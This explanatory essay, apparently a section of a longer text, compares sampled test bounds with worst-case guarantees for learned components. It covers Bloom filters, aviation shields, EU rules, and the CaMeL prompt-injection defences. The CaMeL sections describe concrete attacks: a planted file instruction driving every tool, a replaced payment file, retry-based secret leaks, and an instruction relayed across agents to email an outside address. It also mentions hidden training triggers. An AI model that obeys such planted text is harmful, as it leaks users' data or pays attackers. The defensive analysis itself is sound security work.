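Real attackers have limited time and money, but those limits don't make the sampled bound reliable against them, because attackers learn from their tries. The limits would be enough if attackers could do no better than send ordinary inputs. Adaptive attacks have beaten defences that looked nearly perfect on fixed tests.

Cryptography provides guarantees against limited attackers. Someone with unlimited computing power could break most encryption, so the claim is only that nobody within a stated budget can. But it covers every method within that budget, including those nobody has thought of yet, because it rests on a mathematical problem that experts believe is hard. A test with five attackers covers only the methods those five used. Nasr and colleagues make a similar distinction, and say that a defence lacks this kind of security if a cluster of GPUs can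 break it in 24 hours.

An attacker's limited budget protects a system better when the attacker has to pay for each failure than when they can reuse one they have already found. Suppose that finding a failure costs $10,000 and each use of it brings in $100. An attacker who can use it only once loses $9,900, but one who can use it 1,000 times makes $90,000.

### Attacks outside the guaranteed set

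Worst-case guarantees are also limited, because they cover only the perturbation set and attackers may make changes outside it, such as putting a sticker on a road sign.

This is a good objection to many published certificates, but it doesn't favor the sampled bound, which doesn't cover the attacker's sticker either. A useful guarantee needs a set $S$ that contains everything the adversary can submit. For a controller with five inputs, each with a known physical range, engineers can write down such a set, and a solver can often check the controller over all of it. For images and text, the set would have to contain almost every possible input, and no solver can prove much about a large network over a set like that. The guarantees that do cover every possible text can do so because they don't depend on what the network does.

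### Four questions

Some requirements are averages by definition. A medical model is calibrated if, among the patients to whom it gives a 70 percent risk of a disease, 70 percent have the disease. No single patient can violate this, so calibration isn't a property in the sense used so far and has no worst-case version to prove. Sampling is the natural way to check it. If we sample 1,000 patients to whom the model gives a risk of about 70 percent, Hoeffding's inequality puts the true frequency of the disease within 4.3 percentage points of the observed one, at 95 percent confidence.

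If a single input can violate a safety property, it matters whether someone might choose inputs to cause a failure. Weather conditions and ordinary users' requests aren't chosen that way. But an input can have several authors, and it takes only one hostile author to cause a violation. For example, an email assistant reads its user's request together with messages from strangers, any of whom could be hostile.

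Whether anyone can repeat or copy a failure also matters. If failures come only from chance, a component with failure probability $p$ produces about $Np$ of them in $N$ uses. But if an input that causes a failure once does so every time, anyone who finds such an input can cause $N$ failures by reusing it, however small $p$ is.

The last question is how much harm one failure does. Suppose each failure does harm $h$ and the operator can accept a total expected harm of $H$ over $N$ uses. The failure probability must then be at most $H/(Nh)$, and the zero-failure bound takes about

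$$n\approx\frac{3Nh}{H}$$

clean tests. If a wrong answer costs 10 euros and the operator can accept a loss of 10,000 euros over a million uses, the tester needs only about 3,000 tests. If a single failure would do more harm than the operator can accept, $h$ is larger than $H$, and the tester needs more than three times as many tests as there will ever be uses. In that case sampling can't support the claim before release, even if there is no adversary.

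### Sorting nine requirements

Random sampling can easily bound average error, and it can bound error rates within groups almost as easily if the tester samples each group separately. If a group makes up 1 percent of inputs, 2,995 random inputs include about 30 from that group, and 30 clean results bound its failure rate only at 9.5 percent. To bound the rate at 0.1 percent in each of four groups, with 95 percent confidence that all four bounds hold, the tester needs 4,380 clean tests per group.

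Claims about accidental harmful output can usually rest on sampling too. A person who asks a chatbot an honest question about a medicine doesn't want a dangerous answer and won't try to get it again. Refusal of dangerous requests calls for a worst-case guarantee, even if the model is the same, because the user is the adversary, a prompt that works can spread online, and one success may do great harm. But nobody can prove such a guarantee, since "dangerous help" has no formal definition. Developers can instead make claims about particular attackers with particular budgets, and limit the damage through measures such as monitoring accounts.

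A tester who has measured natural sensor noise, such as rain on a lens, can sample from that noise to test a classifier, because it isn't chosen to target the classifier's weak points. This no longer holds if an attacker can shine a laser at the camera or transmit a false radio signal.

Collision avoidance needs a worst-case guarantee even though other pilots aren't trying to confuse the network. One failure can kill people, every aircraft with the same network makes the same mistake in the same encounter, and the acceptable failure rate is too low to confirm by testing. The network has only five inputs, so a solver can provide this guarantee. Simulated encounters are still useful for estimating how often whole flights end in a near miss, which can't be determined by checking properties of single advisories.

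In a prompt injection, an outside attacker writes part of the input and can send the same text to thousands of assistants. The harm depends on what each assistant can do, which ordinary code can restrict. Hidden triggers are even harder to guard against, because the adversary may be the company that trained the component. Sampling won't find the trigger, and reading the weights may not either. The user can supervise the training or limit what the component can affect.

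The numbers in these model wordings are only examples.

| Requirement | Suitable evidence | Model wording |
|---|---|---|
| Average error | Random sample | "The classifier errs on at most 0.1% of applications like those from March (95% confidence)." |
| Calibration | Random sample | "Of patients like those tested who get a 70% risk, 65 to 75% have the disease (95% confidence)." |
| Group error rates | Random sample of each group | "In each of these four groups, the error rate on cases like those tested is at most 0.1% (95% confidence for all four together)." |
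| Accidental harmful output | Random sample of live traffic | "At most 1 in 1,000 answers to ordinary traffic from March gives harmful advice (95% confidence)." |
| Sensor noise | Random sample of measured noise | "With noise as measured at this airport, at least 99% of runs stay within the limit (95% confidence)." |
| Collision avoidance | Proof, plus simulation | "A solver proved that no input in this box makes the network choose 'clear of conflict'. The proof assumes exact arithmetic." |
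| Refusal of dangerous requests | Attack search | "Attacker A, with 15 rounds per case, succeeded in 3 of 200 cases. Other attackers may do better." |
| Prompt injection | Proof about the surrounding code | "No text in an email can add an action to the assistant's plan, if the interpreter works as specified." |
| Hidden triggers | Control of training, limits on actions | "We found no trigger, but our tests could not have ruled one out. The component can only read these files." |

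### A learned Bloom filter

A Bloom filter is a compact record of a set of keys, such as the addresses of cached web pages. It can wrongly report that a key is in the set (a false positive), but it never wrongly reports that a key is missing (a false negative).

The filter is a row of bits that all start at 0. To store a key, the filter uses $k$ hash functions to map it to $k$ positions and sets the bits there to 1. To look up a key, the filter checks the bits at the key's $k$ positions and returns "yes" if all of them are 1. A stored key always gets a "yes", because nothing turns a bit back to 0. A key outside the set gets a "yes" only if other keys have set all of its bits. If a fraction $\rho$ of the bits are 1, this has probability $\rho^k$.

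That probability is the same for every key outside the set, as long as whoever picks the key knows nothing about the hash functions. As in smoothing, the defender supplies the randomness, so an adversary who must pick keys in advance cannot change the probability by choosing them carefully.

A learned Bloom filter saves memory by putting a trained model in front of a smaller ordinary Bloom filter, the backup. The model $f$ gives each key a score, and the learned filter answers "yes" if the score is at least a threshold $\tau$. Otherwise it checks the backup, which stores every key of the set that scores below $\tau$. *A Model for Learned Bloom Filters and Related Structures* (Mitzenmacher, 2018) works out which guarantees of an ordinary Bloom filter still hold for this design.

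The filter still has no false negatives. If a key in the set scores at least $\tau$, the filter answers "yes". If it scores less, the builder stored it in the backup, which also answers "yes". This holds however well the model has learned, since a useless model only makes the backup larger. The builder gets this worst-case guarantee, for a learned component of any size, by running the model once on each key of a finite, known set.

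The model must give each key the same score in use as during construction. *Algorithms with Predictions* (2020) points out that the set and the model must be final before the builder fills the backup, so a retrained model needs a new backup. Rounding could also make a key that scores just above $\tau$ on the builder's machine score just below it on another, and the backup wouldn't contain that key. Storing every key that scores below $\tau$ plus a small margin would prevent this.

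False positives are another matter. If $D$ is the distribution of queries for keys outside the set and $F(B)$ is the backup's own false-positive rate, the rate for the whole filter is

$$\Pr_{y\sim D}[f(y)\ge\tau]\;+\;\Pr_{y\sim D}[f(y)<\tau]\cdot F(B).$$

Mitzenmacher gives an example in which the keys are numbers below one million. The set contains 500 of the 1,000 numbers from 1,000 to 1,999, chosen at random, and 500 numbers scattered elsewhere. The model learns to say "yes" to everything from 1,000 to 1,999 and "no" to everything else. Suppose the backup, which holds the 500 scattered keys, has a false-positive rate of 0.05 percent. The rate for the whole filter then depends on the queries. (Mitzenmacher's own figures for this example are lower, but they don't follow from the set-up.)

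| Queries for numbers outside the set | False positives |
|---|---|
| Uniform from 0 to 999,999 | 0.1% |
| Uniform from 0 to 99,999 | 0.55% |
| Only from 1,000 to 1,999 | 100% |

With uniform queries, the learned filter matches an ordinary Bloom filter that takes about 14,400 bits, while its backup takes about 7,900 bits. A tester who draws 10,000 uniform queries and sees 10 false positives can correctly bound the false positive rate for uniform queries at 0.17 percent, but an adversary who queries only the numbers from 1,000 to 1,999 gets a false positive every time.

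Mitzenmacher points out that an adversary who knows the data can do this without access to the model, because the model gives high scores to keys that resemble the stored ones. This can also happen by accident, for example in a security product whose everyday queries resemble the addresses on its list.

How much a false positive matters depends on the use. Almashaqbeh, Bishop and Tirmazi (2024), in *Adversary Resilient Learned Bloom Filters*, give the example of a filter that stores trusted senders of email, where a false positive lets spam through. In databases that use ordinary Bloom filters, crafted false positives can slow lookups by a factor of up to eight in RocksDB and up to two in LevelDB. The paper also reports that the games company Roblox cut the cost of some data-processing jobs by 25 percent with learned filters. If nobody outside the company can choose the queries in such a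 job, a sampled false-positive rate is enough.

A partial remedy is the sandwiched filter, which puts another ordinary Bloom filter in front of the model. In the example, a front filter with a false-positive rate of 10 percent would let through only about 50 of the 500 numbers that the model wrongly accepts. But an attacker can find those 50 by trying all 500, and then use them as often as they like.

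Almashaqbeh and colleagues go further and use secret keys to make false positives hard to find. In their strictest setting, the attacker chooses each query after seeing the earlier answers. They prove a cryptographic guarantee: if one-way functions exist, any efficient attacker who makes a limited number of queries can then name a new false positive with probability at most $\varepsilon$. The guarantee covers only new false positives, because naming a key the attacker has already queried doesn't count. The filter doesn't change after a query, so the attacker can reuse any false positive they have found.

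The same filter therefore has one property with a worst-case proof and another that can rest on sampling at one company but needs cryptography at another. Whether sampling is enough depends on the property and how the component is used, so it makes little sense to ask whether a whole component can rest on sampling.

### Shields

The backup filter works because ordinary code provides the guarantee, so nobody has to prove anything about the trained model. A runtime shield applies the same approach to outputs, using code to check each one before it takes effect and replace any that would violate the property.

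For Property 3 of ACAS Xu, the shield would check whether the intruder is in the head-on box. If it is and the network chooses "clear of conflict", the shield would issue the turn with the best score instead. The system would then never issue "clear of conflict" in that box. The network may still fail there, but its failures wouldn't reach the pilot or autopilot. Engineers can use sampling to estimate how often the shield overrides the network, because that rate is an average.

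A shield needs a property that code can check while the system is running and a safe replacement for the network's output. A turn satisfies Property 3 but might violate another property or lead towards a third aircraft. The shield also relies on the measured distance, so a faulty sensor can cause errors in both the shield and the network.

For the model that must refuse certain requests, no known code can check whether an answer is dangerous. Companies can use a second model to screen the answers before the user sees them, and this often helps. But the screening model is also a learned component, and an attacker can search for an answer that gets past both.

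### CaMeL

Code can't recognize a malicious email reliably, but it can control what an assistant does after reading one. Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind built a system on this principle, called CaMeL, in 2025. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, describe its two language models and the interpreter that connects them:

1. The privileged model reads the user's request and the descriptions of the available tools, and writes a short Python program that carries out the request. It never sees emails, web pages or other untrusted text.
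2. The interpreter runs the program. If a step involves reading untrusted text, such as summarizing meeting notes, the quarantined model does it and returns a value. This model can't call any tools.
3. The interpreter keeps track of where each value came from and checks a security policy before each tool call. A policy might forbid emailing private data to anyone without permission to read it.

CaMeL is an agent that fixes its plan before it reads any untrusted text, so that text cannot add a tool call. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) notes that CaMeL treats the model as a black box. The guarantee therefore applies to models far too large for any solver to check.

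CaMeL makes an assistant less useful, though, because many ordinary tasks require acting on what an email or file says. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, ran it on a banking benchmark with 16 tasks and nine attacks per task, repeating each run three times. Some attacked runs did not finish, and the table excludes them.

| Model | Policy checks | Tasks completed without an attack | Successful attacks |
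|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Off | 32 of 48 | 1 of 240 |
| GPT-5.2 | On | 18 of 48 | 0 of 231 |
| MiMo-v2.5 | Off | 34 of 48 | 4 of 382 |
| MiMo-v2.5 | On | 18 of 48 | 0 of 357 |

Turning on CaMeL's policy checks blocked the remaining attacks but cut the number of completed tasks almost in half. The absence of successful attacks is weak evidence by itself, partly because the three repetitions of a run are not independent. Where an attack failed in all 141 runs, three for each of 47 combinations, Garby and colleagues claim a resistance rate of at least 92.4 percent, based on 47 results rather than 141. CaMeL's design is a better reason to expect it to withstand new attacks.

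Stronger models seem to lose less performance with CaMeL. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested it without policy checks on 112 industrial tasks, in a system where one agent delegates work to four others. Success rates fell by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. The testers also had to document the exact format of every tool's output, because the privileged model writes code for data it can't see.

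The guarantee does not cover every prompt injection. Untrusted text can still decide which branch of the program runs, and the protection depends on what the program allows. In one banking task, the user asks the assistant to follow the instructions in a file precisely, and the privileged model wrote a loop that could carry out an instruction for any of the tools. An attacker who controlled the file could then use every tool without adding anything to the program. With the policy checks off, such an attack succeeded twice.

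In another task, the user asks the assistant to pay a bill using the details in a file, which the attacker has replaced. The assistant does what the user asked and pays the attacker. CaMeL's developers consider this attack outside the threats they meant to cover. Garby and colleagues found that it also succeeded against their own system, and they see it as a limit of any defence based on where data came from. Such a defence can prevent the attack only by forbidding payments based on files, which also blocks the legitimate version of the task.

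CaMeL also doesn't protect against a malicious user, because it treats the user's request as fully trusted. *CaMeLoT* (2026) points out that CaMeL's policies check one tool call at a time, so they can't naturally express requirements on a whole run, such as that a task eventually finishes.

CaMeL's interpreter is ordinary code and has bugs. Garby and colleagues found that it can lose track of secrets. It marks a variable as secret if the program changes that variable in a branch that depends on a secret. If the program skips the branch, the variable stays unmarked, even though its unchanged value reveals that the branch was skipped. They also found that the loop that retries failed programs runs outside the part that tracks secrets, so an attacker could use retries to extract a secret one bit at a time.

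The proposed solution is a small programming language for agents, with a proof in Lean that its interpreter tracks information correctly. An agent written in it completed 36 of the 48 banking tasks with GPT-5.2. Across three models, only two of 1,296 attacked runs succeeded, both through the replaced-file attack. The agent does better than CaMeL with policy checks partly because its programs can declare a particular piece of untrusted data acceptable before reading it. When programs could not do this, the replaced-file attack failed, but with one of the models the agent completed only 30 tasks instead of 36.

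A guarantee for one agent may not hold for several working together. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and asked it to send a colleague a summary of some job applicants on Slack. One agent read the database, the orchestrator summarized the result, and a third agent sent the message. An instruction planted in the database passed through the first two agents as untrusted data. The orchestrator included the summary in its request to the third agent, which trusts the orchestrator's requests as it would a user's. The third agent's privileged model read the planted instruction and added an email to an outside address.

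They proved that this is possible in any such system with more than one agent and at least one untrusted source of data, as long as the agents can pass results on freely. Their fix, multi-CaMeL, separates each request into instructions and data, and the interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. In tests with 949 attacks on each of five models, an average of 12.9 percent of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2 percent with CaMeL on each agent, and none with multi-CaMeL. Multi-CaMeL lowered success on the industrial tasks by a further 3.2 points on average.

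### European rules

The EU AI Act makes a distinction similar to the one between chance and adversaries. Article 15 sets requirements for the accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity of high-risk systems (European Commission, *Article 15*). Paragraph 4 requires these systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, and mentions backup and fail-safe plans, which could include a shield. Paragraph 5 requires resilience against third parties who exploit a system's vulnerabilities, including with inputs designed to make a model err. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) read paragraph 4 as covering unintentional causes and paragraph 5 as covering deliberate ones.

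A sampled bound is therefore natural evidence for paragraph 4 but weak evidence for paragraph 5. Neither paragraph requires a proof or specifies a failure rate. The levels have to be "appropriate", and providers must state in the instructions for use how accurate a system is and how they measured it. The article doesn't require them to state which distribution the accuracy figure applies to, although the figure means little without it. General-purpose models, such as the one behind a chatbot, come under separate requirements in Article 55.

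The Act leaves the details to technical standards, most of which are unfinished. DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), an entry in the German standards body's catalogue, lists the cybersecurity standard as a draft from June 2026. The draft covers adversarial inputs and is meant to give objective criteria for judging whether a protective measure is adequate. Luxembourg's Portail Qualité lists a quality management standard as published and those for risk management and cybersecurity as still in development. There is some time left because the European Union amended the Act in 2026, and the requirements now apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses such as hiring and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products such as medical devices.

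Aircraft mostly fall outside the Act, but new aviation rules on AI safety components have to take its requirements into account. For this purpose, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, which it published for comment on 10 November 2025, according to the Czech Civil Aviation Authority's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025). Unmanned Airspace reports that they cover supervised and unsupervised learning in systems that assist people or work with them, and leave generative AI and reinforcement learning for later. A second proposal is to build the specifications into the rules for each area of aviation. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported that the agency was still moving towards those requirements in September 2026.

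EASA asks developers to define the conditions under which a learned component must work, which gives both testers and solvers something definite to check. EASA and Collins Aerospace's *IPC Project ForMuLA* (2023) applied formal methods to the robustness of learned models and concluded that the tools needed further development to handle models with many inputs.

### How developers word their rates

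No rule yet requires developers to use wordings like those in the table, but some developers come close. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, for example, gives a confidence interval for one refusal rate and the number of attempts for another result. Its figure for refusals in cyber jailbreak tests depends on the attackers as much as on the model, so anyone who repeats it should also say who the attackers were and what they could try.

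Peters-Gill and colleagues are similarly careful about a result of zero. None of their 949 attacks succeeded against GPT-5.5, either with multi-CaMeL or without any CaMeL, so both success rates have the same confidence interval, from 0 to 0.4 percent. They warn that the result without CaMeL may reflect only the attacks in the benchmark, and that adaptive attackers have beaten every leading model in larger tests. The result with multi-CaMeL is also supported by an argument that no text can add a step to the plan.
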